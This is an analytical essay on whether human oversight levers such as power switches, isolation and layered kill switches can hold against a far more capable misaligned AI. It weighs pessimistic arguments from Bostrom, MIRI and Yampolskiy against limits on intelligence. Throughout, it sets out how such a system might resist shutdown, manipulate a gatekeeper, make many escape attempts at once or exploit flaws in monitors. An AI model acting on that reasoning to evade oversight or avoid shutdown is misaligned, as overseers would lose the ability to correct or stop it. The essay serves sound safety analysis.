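# Whether any human oversight lever survives an unbounded capability gap with a misaligned AI

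## What an oversight lever is, and what an unbounded capability gap means

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is what people do to watch an AI system and to stop, limit or correct it when it goes wrong. For most systems in use, this resembles supervising any other automated machinery. It gets harder when the system is much more capable than its overseers. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the prospect of people losing control of machines. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Some experts consider this implausible. Others think it is likely enough to merit attention because the consequences could be so severe, and some of them consider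 even human extinction plausible.

People have long disputed the word "impossible" in that definition. One side holds that a system far enough above human ability, with goals its makers did not intend, would get around every means people have of stopping it, including the power switch. They usually mean a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The other side holds that crude physical and institutional controls keep working however clever the system becomes, because extra intelligence eventually helps less and less, or stops helping. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly because each uses terms loosely.

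### Levers, from fine to coarse

An oversight lever is any means by which people can stop, limit or correct an AI system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes several for a hospital tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist who spots a wrong reading can override it. If the errors form a pattern, a governance committee can limit the tool to certain groups of patients, or the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions. Suspending the tool doesn't require the expert knowledge of a scan that overriding a reading does, only the knowledge that something is wrong with the tool.

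*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes measures that escalate much more sharply, for systems that have already escaped human control. The mildest are closer monitoring and the isolation of particular machines. Next come network shutdowns and the denial of computing power. The most extreme is shutting down critical infrastructure such as electricity, accepting catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse.

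A coarse lever works without any understanding of what the system is thinking. Examples are cutting power and refusing a licence. Cutting power is attractive because a datacentre without electricity computes nothing, whatever its software had planned. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls last-resort shutdown relatively straightforward technically, as long as the systems are contained in datacentres.

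Laws can also require levers. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced by the German firm DATUREX, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override its output or halt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure. That duty starts on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to SAIG's guide to the article.

### Noticing, deciding, taking effect

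An oversight lever, such as a stop button, works only if people notice a problem and decide to act, and the action then takes effect. Gaube and colleagues describe a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists the steps as detect, understand, decide and intervene. The three-step version treats understanding as part of noticing, because a coarse lever requires little understanding.

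*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four conditions, taken from earlier work, that an effective overseer must meet. Each applies to one of the steps. To notice a risk, the overseer needs "epistemic access", which means enough knowledge to recognise it. To decide, the overseer needs self-control (not being exhausted or drunk) and fitting intentions (being motivated to do the job properly). For the decision to take effect, the overseer needs causal power, which means having the means to intervene.

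The lever works only if every step succeeds, so the steps' probabilities multiply. If overseers notice a dangerous problem nine times in ten, decide to act nine times in ten when they notice, and succeed nine times in ten when they act, the lever works about 73% of the time. If any one of those rates falls to zero, the lever never works. An opponent of the lever only has to make the weakest step fail.

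For a power switch to work, people must notice that something is wrong, decide to cut the power, and stop the system by doing so. Arguments about power switches tend to focus on the last step. The coarseness of a power cut helps with that step and somewhat with the first, because people need to know only that something is wrong, not what. But it makes the decision harder. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure could cause a supply-chain catastrophe and that losing power could disable life-support equipment. Officials who know this will hesitate, and they may have little time, since some incidents could unfold faster than humans can decide.

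Some safeguards can work before people run through the sequence. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that automated limits can act on warning signals before anyone understands the problem, and that some safeguards block hazardous actions without anyone detecting a specific danger. For example, a system without permission to move money cannot move it through the channel that permission controls, even if nobody is watching. People still do the noticing and deciding in these cases, but they do it in advance, when they design the limit. The limit still has to hold, and people still have to leave it in place.

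### Misaligned systems and the reason to avoid shutdown

Everything so far applies equally to faulty and hostile machines, but the dispute about limits concerns misaligned systems, which pursue goals that their developers or overseers did not intend. This can happen without malice. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, because it had learned a goal that fitted the training perfectly but was not the one the researchers intended.

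An agent that goes to the wrong place in a game is easy to stop, but a misaligned goal is more worrying once a system can plan. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, and he illustrated the point in a talk the same year with a chess robot. If the robot's goal is to play good chess, any course of action that ends with it being switched off is bad by that standard, because it can then play no more chess. This reasoning doesn't require the robot to fear death or feel anything at all.

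The strength of a system's reason to avoid shutdown equals the chance of shutdown multiplied by how much worse its goal fares when it is off. As an invented example, suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if its owners turn it off, and there is a 10% chance that they will. Removing that chance would gain it 100 games on average. It therefore has reason to use any way of avoiding shutdown that it expects to lose it fewer than 100 games, counting the risk that the attempt fails and provokes the shutdown.

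The same calculation works for most other goals. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro applies it to "almost any simple goal", and also to resources and self-copying. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that a wide range of goals share common means, including self-preservation.

Omohundro mentions "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, as exceptions to these drives. A system that has finished its task, or whose goal concerns only the next few seconds, also has no reason to resist shutdown, because shutdown would not hinder its goal. Omohundro calls the drives tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so designers may be able to counteract them.

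In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study what a rational agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose, and found that it would be biased towards certain kinds of choice, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve its present desires. Although a bias is weaker than a drive, the bias towards preserving desires gives an agent a reason to resist retraining, which is also an oversight lever. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise caution that not every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention.

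So the argument establishes a reason, which can be outweighed or designed away. The dispute about levers requires only the conditional claim that if a system has an unintended goal that shutdown would frustrate, and can plan around its overseers, then the overseers face an opponent. Gruetzemacher bases the whole response framework on the difference between accidental failures, which stop when people break the connections that sustain them, and adversaries, which adapt to each countermeasure. An adversary also has reason to interfere at all three steps, since people can't decide or act on a problem that nobody notices.

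### The gap as a difference

How well an opponent can interfere depends on the capability gap, which is how far the system's ability to get results exceeds that of the people and tools overseeing it. Sienicki and Sienicki write it as a subtraction:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t. C_control stands for the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical safeguards to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt what those systems do. By definition, the gap between them, G, widens if C_AI grows faster than C_control.

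The same paper explains that a widening gap does not necessarily mean control is failing. Safeguards may have margin to spare, so the gap can widen for some time without harm. It may also already be too large even if it has not moved in years. Control depends on whether G has passed the level at which a particular set of safeguards stops being adequate, and nobody has measured that level. There is no agreed scale for either quantity, so Sienicki and Sienicki offer the formula as shorthand and warn that a single total could hide a fatal weakness in one channel behind improvements in others.

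The formula's second term correctly counts not only human brainpower but also institutions and tools, which may include other AI systems. Casual talk of "superintelligence versus humans" leaves these out. People can narrow the gap by limiting the AI's capability or by improving their own institutions and tools.

### The gap as a rating

A second definition gives the gap a number, at the price of tying it to a particular contest. Chess players carry Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often each player wins. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight in the same way, as a game between a guard and a stronger system trying to get past it, and have fitted ratings to games of this kind between language models. If the system's rating exceeds the guard's by some gap, the guard's chance of winning is

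1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

With no gap, the guard's chance of winning is 1/2. At a gap of 400 points it is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. At 800 it is 1/(1 + 100), or about 1%, and at 1,200 it is about one in a thousand. Every further 400 points divides the guard's odds by ten. The chance stays above zero at any finite gap, but it falls below any positive threshold if the gap grows enough.

An unbounded gap is one that people assume will grow past any fixed size. Under this formula, the weaker side's chances then shrink towards zero, but that conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption. Engels and colleagues distinguish a player's general rating, a measure of broad competence, from its rating at a specific game, and they connect the two with a line that is flat at each end. Below some minimum competence, small improvements don't help a player win, which is why the average toddler wins no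 chess games. Above that minimum, more general ability brings more skill at the game. The line eventually goes flat again because the player has nothing left to learn, as in noughts and crosses, where two superintelligent players always draw.

That upper plateau is a ceiling, a level beyond which more intelligence brings no further advantage at a task. To test the idea, Engels and colleagues had language models write programs to play a counting game in which two players take turns raising a count by one to four and whoever says 21 wins. The programs' ratings followed the expected shape, apart from some stray results among the weaker models, and levelled off once models found the perfect strategy. The first player can beat any opponent by saying 1 and then answering every move so that the count lands on 6, 11, 16 and 21.

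Suppose the system's general lead over its overseers keeps growing, and each point of that lead adds one point to its lead in the contest over some lever, until the system hits its ceiling in that contest 400 points above the guard. Its lead over the guard then stays at 400 points, however large its general lead becomes.

| System's general lead | Guard's chance, no ceiling | Guard's chance, ceiling at 400 |
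| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 400 | 9% | 9% |
| 800 | 1% | 9% |
| 1,200 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 2,000 | 0.001% | 9% |

The guard's chance now has a floor, which depends on the system's ceiling. A floor of 9% is very low for a safeguard against catastrophe. If the ceiling were 400 points below the guard's rating, the floor would be 91%, but a guard who wins 91% of independent contests wins ten in a row only about 39% of the time. The argument for a lever therefore has to show that the ceiling is low enough, which is harder than showing that one exists.

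Diminishing returns are different from a ceiling. Returns diminish when each further gain in intelligence brings a smaller gain in results, but the results can still grow without limit. For example, if a system's rating in some contest rises by 100 points each time its ability doubles, returns diminish steadily and the rating still has no upper limit. Diminishing returns can give the overseers more time, or make a lever so hard to defeat that no one can build a system capable of it. But without a ceiling, the guard's chance still goes to zero as the gap grows, only more slowly.

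### What "no lever survives" could mean

The sentence "no lever survives an unbounded capability gap" can express at least three claims.

- **Claim A:** for each lever, there is some gap that defeats it.
- **Claim B:** there is one gap that defeats all the levers.
- **Claim C:** a gap reachable in the real world defeats every lever people could have in place.

The Elo formula never gives a chance of zero, so "defeats" needs a threshold. Here, a lever is defeated when its chance of working falls below 1%. If the system's rating in the contest over a lever can rise without limit, claim A automatically holds for that lever, which is defeated at a gap of about 800 points. If a ceiling permanently keeps the guard's chance above 1%, claim A is false for that lever, and so is claim B.

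Claims A and B differ only in the order of "each lever" and "some gap". To get from A to B, we must assume that the list of levers is finite and that a lever that fails at one gap also fails at every larger gap. By A, each lever has a gap that defeats it. Since the list is finite, there is a largest gap among these, and by the second assumption it defeats every lever.

Having many levers offers less protection than one might expect. Suppose people have ten levers. The system can hold the chance that at least one works to 1% or less by pushing each lever's chance down to 0.1%, because the combined chance is at most the sum of the ten. On the Elo scale, going from one lever to ten raises the gap the system needs from about 800 points to about 1,200, which an unbounded gap still exceeds.

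Both assumptions can fail. In an endless series of levers where the first fails at a gap of 1, the second at a gap of 2, and so on, every lever fails at some gap, but no single gap defeats them all. People never have infinitely many levers at once, but overseers who add a stronger lever each time the gap grows are working through such a series for as long as they can keep adding stronger ones.

The other assumption, that a lever that fails at one capability gap also fails at every larger one, seems right for locks and power cables but is less clear for deterrents. Gruetzemacher argues that credible containment measures could deter a hostile system by making the outcome of a takeover harder to predict. Such a threat cannot deter a system too limited to foresee it, so it may begin to work only as capability rises. A power switch might therefore work at small gaps and a deterrent at large ones,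 leaving no gap at which both fail.

Claim C does not follow from A, B, or both together. Suppose a particular arrangement of power switches fails only against a system 3,000 points ahead, and no system anyone can build will ever be more than 1,500 points ahead. Then some gap defeats the switches, and some gap may well defeat every lever, but the switches still work in every situation people will ever face. C does imply both A and B for the levers people could have in place.

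Claim C is the one that matters in practice, because any government or laboratory will face a particular system with a finite lead over the people and tools around it, never an unbounded gap. It will need to know whether any lever it has, or could have prepared, still works. Establishing C requires saying how large a gap the real world permits and showing that every lever within human reach fails by that point. Refuting it takes a single lever that works reliably enough to matter at the largest gap anyone could actually meet. Someone can accept claim A in full and still reject C, and many replies to the pessimistic argument amount to that, even when they seem to deny that a superior opponent would win in the limit.

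## The argument that a sufficiently superior system defeats every lever

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the pessimistic argument much of its present form. Bostrom warned that an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences, so they would probably have only one chance to get those preferences right. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are more pessimistic. *The Problem* (2025) summarizes MIRI's case, and the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) answers objections one at a time. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI.

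Their shared case about levers has four premises:

1. The system has a reason to keep its ability to act.
2. Every lever runs through people, machines and channels that the system can affect.
3. Each of these has a flaw.
4. A superior enough system finds such a flaw and uses it before anyone pulls the lever.

The argument works only if all four premises hold. Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets only about 66% confidence in the conclusion. MIRI's leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively. If that figure rested on these four premises alone, their probabilities would have to average about 97%.

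### Why the system would resist

Omohundro's chess robot avoids shutdown because it can't play chess when it is off. MIRI reaches the same conclusion by considering what long projects require. To finish one despite repeated disruptions, a system has to keep anticipating obstacles and working around them. MIRI's example is Stockfish, the top chess program, which abandons a plan as soon as its opponent blocks it but keeps trying to win. For a system that approaches the whole world this way, a person about to switch it off is one more obstacle. Developers can't easily remove this tendency and keep the system useful, because the persistence that helps it work around a failed experiment also helps it work around an overseer.

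Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce goals nobody intended, partly because evolution did. It favoured humans who survived and reproduced, and they ended up craving ice cream. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book, objects that AI companies can pause training to run tests and make changes, which no engineer did during evolution. MIRI answers that tests happen while the system has no real chance to take over, and a system waiting for its chance would pass them. Kraus sees no proof that conditions during testing are so cleanly separate from those in which a system could take over. If capability rises gradually, lessons from weaker systems may carry over to stronger ones.

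This disagreement is relevant to how often misaligned systems will appear, but less so to whether any oversight lever survives, which depends on what happens once such a system exists.

### What a lever runs through

Pulling a power switch involves a person, a cable, some equipment and whatever information led the person to act. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on their book's website, under *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, that a useful system will always be able to affect things like these. They imagine developers who let an AI talk only to one person, Alice, and hope to get miraculous new technology through her. To build something no human could have designed, Alice has to carry out steps she doesn't understand, which lets the AI act in the world through her. Yudkowsky and Soares think a clever enough AI could also manipulate Alice, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

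On the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that an AI would affect nothing if people buried its computers in a dozen metres of concrete and never went near them. They call such an AI safe but useless. But this isolation is an oversight lever, since it limits what the system can do, and on their account it works at any capability gap. So the pessimists hold only that every lever fails on a system that people also use.

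How much room this leaves for oversight depends on the options between complete isolation and open internet access. Yudkowsky and Soares think people lose the safety of isolation as soon as they let the system affect the world enough to be useful. That conclusion seems hasty. A system limited to answering yes or no when engineers ask whether a bridge will carry its load has far less influence than one that designs the bridge, and the engineers can test the bridge afterwards. However, companies show little interest in such restricted uses. According to the website, they connect their systems to the internet and to people's email because it is profitable.

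Being able to influence Alice also doesn't necessarily give an AI control of the lever. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, defines a system's control as the set of actions it can carry out, given its permissions, tools, physical access and institutional authorisations. On this definition, a system that can talk Alice into anything gains only the actions she can take. If cutting or restoring the power also requires someone else's approval, persuading her isn't enough. A second person who doesn't understand the AI's designs adds little if their job is to check those designs for hidden dangers, but they don't need to understand the designs to keep a switch within reach.

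Yudkowsky has some evidence that a gatekeeper can fail. In a private chat, he once played an AI and, without superhuman ability, persuaded a volunteer to let it out, even though this cost the volunteer $20. But the volunteer was alone, knew the AI was imaginary and had only $20 at stake, so the result is weak evidence of how several people would guard something that could kill them.

A writer in The Spectator is optimistic because a machine that had to trick, bribe or frighten people would be one they could still switch off. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it would have other ways to escape, after which people could no longer switch it off. These positions are compatible, because a lever that a system has to get past works now but may no longer work when people try to use it.

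### The universal exploitability premise

The last two premises together amount to what Luuk calls the universal exploitability premise: every sufficiently complex system contains a flaw that leads to critical authority, and a superintelligence will find it. Luuk accepts that if this premise is true, keeping AI safe by restricting what it can do is ultimately futile, and giving it the right goals is the only lever left.

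Security experience gives the premise some support. In *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021), the security technologist Bruce Schneier predicted that AI would find vulnerabilities in social, economic and political systems and exploit them at unprecedented speed and scale. His prediction did not assume superintelligence or even ill intent. On this view, laws and committees are no safer than software. But an AI that can find flaws in all sorts of systems may not find a fatal flaw in every one. The premise also covers only "sufficiently complex" systems, which a circuit breaker is not. Applying it to a breaker means counting the surrounding people and procedures as part of the system, which is reasonable for a large datacentre but less so for a diesel generator that one person can turn off by hand.

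Luuk's main objection is that the premise doesn't follow from superintelligence. For a system to get past a lever quickly, a suitable flaw must exist. The system must also find it, have the information and access to exploit it, and act before people mount countermeasures. Whether these conditions hold depends on the particular design, so people have to examine that design rather than infer the answer from the attacker's intelligence.

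Greater intelligence won't help a system find a flaw that gives access to an oversight lever if no such flaw exists. A hospital's booking software, for example, may be full of errors, none of which gives anyone access to the hospital's power supply.

Finding a flaw, if one exists, takes information. Bostrom argued that withholding information from a superintelligence would be an unreliable check, because it could infer a lot from little evidence. Luuk answers that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but only knew it existed once they detected it in 2012. Similarly, a system may be confident that a lock has a weakness, but it often has to try the lock to be sure, and a failed attempt may alert its overseers.

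A system can't exploit even an obvious flaw if it can neither reach it nor influence anyone who can. Luuk concedes most on timing, accepting that in purely digital settings with no independent physical gate, a system might get past the controls and act before anyone could respond. Luuk's objection is therefore a much stronger defense of a hand-operated switch than of software permissions.

The objection shows that the universal exploitability premise needs evidence for each design, but not that any real design is free of fatal flaws. Luuk's simulation can't show this either, because it models approval gates as delays that no agent can bypass.

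### One flaw against many safeguards

People who defend the premise reply that a defender has to close every flaw, while an attacker needs only one. MIRI makes this point about takeover attempts, arguing that a superintelligence could prepare many at once and would need only one to work. If a lever has 100 independent points where it could fail, and each has a 99% chance of being sound, the chance that all of them are sound is about 37%. With 500 such points, it is below 1%.

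That calculation assumes that a single flaw is enough. Designers can also make an attacker defeat several safeguards in a row. If three independent safeguards each fail one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies are experimenting with such layers, which detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents responsible and shut down the resources they run on. But the safeguards may not be independent. Three that rely on the same software, or the same exhausted supervisor, can all fail at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and an adversary has good reason to look for one.

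A failed attempt can also end the system's chances if people catch it. Suppose that each attempt to get past a lever has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance that people catch and stop the system, and that otherwise it can try again. Even with unlimited attempts, its chance of succeeding before people catch it is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

The pessimists have two good answers to this. First, a more capable system would be harder to catch. If people catch it on only 0.01% of attempts, its chance of eventual success rises from 9% to 99%. Second, it needn't make its attempts one by one. If it makes a hundred independent attempts at once, each with a 1% chance of success, at least one succeeds about 63% of the time, and catching the rest may come too late. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers the question "Can we just pull the plug?" with "A smart AI escapes before you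 know there's an issue," which corresponds to a catch rate close to zero in the example.

Whether the catch rate would be so low depends partly on what people do beforehand. Kraus notes that the fictional AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book gets past many obstacles, and that people could strengthen their defences at each one. People could also have cheap, fast language models continuously review a system's memory and outputs. By the time a superintelligence emerges, there might be billions of other capable AI agents, and some might oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect these agents to collude with one another and leave humans out, since people wouldn't know how to steer them either. Kraus replies that alignment may be easier than they think, and needn't be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

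The same disagreement comes up in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, an online discussion of a reply to a well-known takeover scenario by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. One participant says Buterin grants the scenario's whole timeline for the sake of argument and disputes only the final steps. Another predicts that anyone who wrote out the defenders' side in detail would struggle to explain who builds the defensive tools, and when, if a hostile system is already working to undermine them. The challenge is fair, and people can meet it only by building the tools early.

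### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

People who ask exactly how a system would defeat a given lever often get no specific answer. Pessimists expect this, and consider it only weak evidence that the system couldn't do it. An amateur playing Stockfish can be almost certain of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. An amateur who could predict those moves could play as well as Stockfish. *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI* quotes Yampolskiy making the point with a dog, which might imagine that its owner could bite it to death but can't understand the other ways a human could kill it.

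Failing to find a route past a lever is evidence that none exists, but the strength of that evidence depends on how good people are at finding such routes. Suppose some experts put the chance that a route exists at 50%, then search and find nothing. If their search had a 90% chance of finding a route if one existed, they should lower their estimate to 9%. If it had only a 5% chance, because most routes are beyond human understanding, they should lower it only to 49%.

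The unpredictability argument is right about this, but its users tend to overlook that the 49% comes almost entirely from the 50% that the experts started with. The argument explains why a fruitless search shouldn't lower the estimate much, but not why the estimate should have been high in the first place. A high estimate is justified for chess engines by their long record of beating humans, but there is no such record of superintelligences defeating power switches.

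The step from chess to the world needs its own justification. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the most widely used AI textbook, takes this step in a passage that MIRI quotes, describing the world as a larger chessboard on which machines may one day make better moves than people. *The Problem* adds that the world is harder to defend than a chessboard because it offers so many more options, so people could anticipate a hundred kinds of attack and still miss most of them.

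The online essay *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* justifies the step by definition. It rejects the book's evolutionary argument but accepts its conclusion, defining intelligence as the ability to choose what happens in spite of opposition. Under this definition, building something more intelligent than humanity means giving up control. But nobody can tell in advance whether a system that is brilliant at mathematics and planning is intelligent in this sense. If a system's superiority means that it wins contests with its overseers, it is trivially true that a superior system wins them. To say anything about levers, people have to measure the capability gap in some way other than by counting defeated levers.

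The essay also makes a better argument, based on a five-a-side video game. An average player has a rating of about 2,000, the best have about 14,000, and every 1,500 points triples a team's odds of winning. The best players are eight such steps above average, which gives odds of 3⁸, or 6,561, to 1. A slight edge in each decision can therefore add up to near-certain victory. But the calculation applies to games that would otherwise be even.

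Some chess positions are hopeless for any player. If Stockfish has a lone king against a king and queen, and the side with the queen moves first, a beginner who has learned the technique will win every time, even though Stockfish is by far the better player. Expecting the stronger player to win without foreseeing the moves makes sense only in positions where winning moves may exist. People who trust coarse levers think, in effect, that humans have a winning position like the beginner's. They might be wrong, but Stockfish's record from the usual starting position doesn't show that they are.

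In the real world, each side starts with an advantage. People have nearly all the material, including the power stations, the police and the buildings that house the computers, and they can change the rules during play. The system may know much more about people than they know about it. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a version of chess in which White sees only its own pieces and Black's pawns, while Black sees everything. An AI with access to people's devices would have Black's advantage, and could spend its effort on thinking ahead instead of guessing what people were doing.

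Even within a closed game, the stronger player can have a weakness that much weaker players can exploit. KataGo, the best open-source program for the board game Go, typically beats the best humans. In 2022, according to Scientific American, researchers reported training bots that regularly beat KataGo, although human amateurs could beat the bots. KataGo beats amateurs, so these results form a cycle, which Elo ratings can't represent. People could also understand the bots' tricks and use them against KataGo themselves.

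This finding makes the universal exploitability premise count against the attacker too, because if every sufficiently complex system has a fatal flaw, a superintelligence has one. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers "No" to the question *Won't we be able to exploit the AI's critical weakness?* and calls the idea Hollywood logic. But its examples are weaknesses like a lack of creativity or an inability to understand love, which are nothing like KataGo's blind spot. Still, the researchers found that blind spot by training bots specifically to beat KataGo. People facing a hostile superintelligence might have no chance to practice against it, and it could look for its own blind spots first.

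### Armies, animals and prisoners

MIRI compares a war between a superintelligence and humanity to one between a 21st-century army and an 11th-century army. At a minimum, it pictures a superintelligence as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than ordinary humans, which gives them about two centuries of thinking each week. MIRI accepts that technology wouldn't advance 10,000 times faster, because tests take time, but still expects the superintelligence to have an overwhelming lead.

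Cortés and Pizarro brought down the Aztec and Inca empires, each with a core of a few hundred Spaniards. Cortés had the help of local peoples who hated Aztec power, Pizarro arrived during an Inca civil war, and epidemics weakened both empires. These conquests show that a small force can defeat a society that looks much stronger, largely by exploiting its divisions, so humanity's greater numbers may not protect it from a misaligned AI. But they are weak evidence about the effects of an intelligence gap, because the Spaniards were not more intelligent than the people they conquered. The empires also hadn't built their invaders and didn't control what kept them running, whereas people build an AI in a datacentre and control what keeps it running.

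Comparisons with animals do involve a large gap in intelligence. MIRI uses horses to argue against the hope that a superintelligence would keep trading with humans because both sides can gain from trade. After people invented the car, they replaced their horses and turned the surplus animals into glue. The example works well against that hope, but it is less useful for judging oversight levers, because horses never had a lever over humans that could have been tested.

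One reader of the newsletter Understanding AI agrees that there are few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, but suggests that humans are an exception, because their DNA, bodies and chemistry tightly constrain them despite their intelligence. This is partly persuasive, since no amount of intelligence lets a person live without oxygen, and a computer's need for electricity may be just as hard to escape. But genes don't oversee anyone, and people work against what evolution selected for whenever they use contraception.

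Luuk's example of political rulers is more useful. Leaders of ordinary ability who inherit an autocratic state can impose sweeping changes on a whole country, including its cleverest citizens, because they control its budgets, personnel and means of coercion. Napoleon's two exiles show how much can depend on a lever's design. He was a better general than most of his opponents, but a coalition still confined him to the island of Elba in 1814. He escaped within a year. The second time, his captors sent him to Saint Helena, far out in the Atlantic, where he stayed until he died.

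In these cases, though, the capability gap was small or even favored the side holding the lever. A dull dictator rules through thousands of able officials, who together are more capable than any single subject. Napoleon's guards were human like him and could guess roughly what he might try. History has no example of people designing a lever in advance to control something far more intelligent than all of them together. The historical cases show that superior ability often wins and that position can outweigh it, but not which would prevail at a very large gap.

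### Yampolskiy's uncontrollability thesis

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, considers how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. The paper's thesis is that this problem has no solution, so people can hope for safer AI but never for AI that is 100% safe. It quotes an old remark by Yudkowsky that "impossible" can mean either that someone has proved a thing impossible from stated axioms or merely that "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy aims for the first meaning, rather than an argument by analogy. The paper describes shut-off mechanisms and restricted environments as temporary measures at best, and says that experts generally agree.

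Part of the case concerns the burden of proof. Yampolskiy writes that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and that nobody has shown this for the control of superintelligence. That is a good reason for caution in building a superintelligence, but it isn't evidence that control is impossible, since a problem may have a solution that nobody has yet shown to exist. Yampolskiy also quotes Yudkowsky's warning that an impossibility claim covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so one counterexample refutes it.

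The argument's second problem is that it demands 100% safety. A lever that works 99.9% of the time doesn't meet that standard, but it hasn't been defeated either. Yampolskiy equates the two by asserting that there is no such thing as partial safety when existence is at stake. The assertion has some force when a lever is tested repeatedly. If it faces one serious test a year and fails 1% of them, it has only about a 37% chance of lasting a century. But the chance rises to about 90% at a failure rate of 0.1%, and to about 99% at 0.01%. Partial safety therefore exists and is worth having, since the last of these levers is much more likely to survive the century than the first, even though neither is perfect.

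Yampolskiy also chooses to study the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He reasons, correctly, that anyone who could control such a system could control easier ones too. But failing to control the worst case doesn't mean failing to control a system that has stopped improving, or one that is only somewhat more capable than its overseers. Yampolskiy agrees that people can fully verify and control a simple program that plays noughts and crosses, and leaves the cases in between for future work. He also says that progress in technology will eventually force people to face the hardest case, but that is a forecast about what people will build, which an impossibility result can't establish.

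### How far the four premises reach

Suppose that all four premises are true of every lever on a system that people use. Then, for each lever, there is some capability gap at which the system is "superior enough", in the sense of the last premise, to get past it. This is claim A, except that it leaves out buried and useless systems. Without the universal exploitability premise, the argument doesn't get this far, because some lever may have no flaw within the system's reach, and such a lever would hold at any gap.

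Claim B, that a single gap defeats all the levers, follows from claim A only if the list of levers is finite and no lever starts working again at a larger gap. The four premises don't include either assumption.

The argument alone doesn't establish claim C, that a gap reachable in the real world defeats every lever people could have in place. Its premises don't specify how superior "superior enough" is, or whether anyone can build a system that far ahead. A large lead might not be necessary. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI systems of human-level ability could win if they quickly came to rival human civilisation in population and resources. This route to claim C depends on whether people could stop those systems from multiplying and gathering resources while they were still few.

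## Ceilings and diminishing returns in what intelligence can achieve

The pessimistic argument depends on the system's advantage growing until it defeats every lever. People who trust coarse levers often reply that extra intelligence stops helping at some point, citing four kinds of limit. Physics limits how much any machine can compute, and chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict. Some tasks leave little room for extra skill. Learning how the physical world behaves requires experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is. All four limits are real, but they take effect at very different levels of intelligence.

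### Physical limits on computation

No signal travels faster than light, and any ordinary computer must use a minimum amount of energy to erase a bit of information. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that minimum in 1961, and at room temperature it is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A system that kept growing would also eventually run out of matter and usable energy, so no capability gap can grow forever.

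These limits are far above the human brain, though. The brain uses about 20 watts, which at Landauer's minimum is enough for roughly 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Its roughly hundred trillion synapses each transmit about one signal a second, so a computer at the limit could perform about 70 million erasures for every signal in the brain on the same power. Nerve signals also travel at no more than about 120 metres a second, 2.5 million times slower than light. The comparison is crude, since nobody knows how many erasures it takes to replicate what a synapse does, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of millions for physics to put the ceiling near human level.

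Chips and electricity run short much sooner, but people can end those shortages by building more factories and power stations, so they don't limit intelligence itself. They hold a system back only while people choose not to supply it, which makes them more like oversight levers than ceilings.

### Limits on prediction

Heninger and Johnson argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that no intelligence can predict people perfectly, because parts of the world are chaotic, meaning that small errors grow exponentially. This limit matters for oversight because a system that could predict people perfectly would know exactly what to say to the person who can shut it down.

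As an invented example, suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every hour, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some fixed size. If the error starts at ε and the largest tolerable error is Δ, the forecast lasts

log₂(Δ/ε) hours

If the error in a weather forecast doubles every hour, measuring the weather a million times more precisely extends the forecast by log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 hours. Another million-fold improvement adds only another 20 hours.

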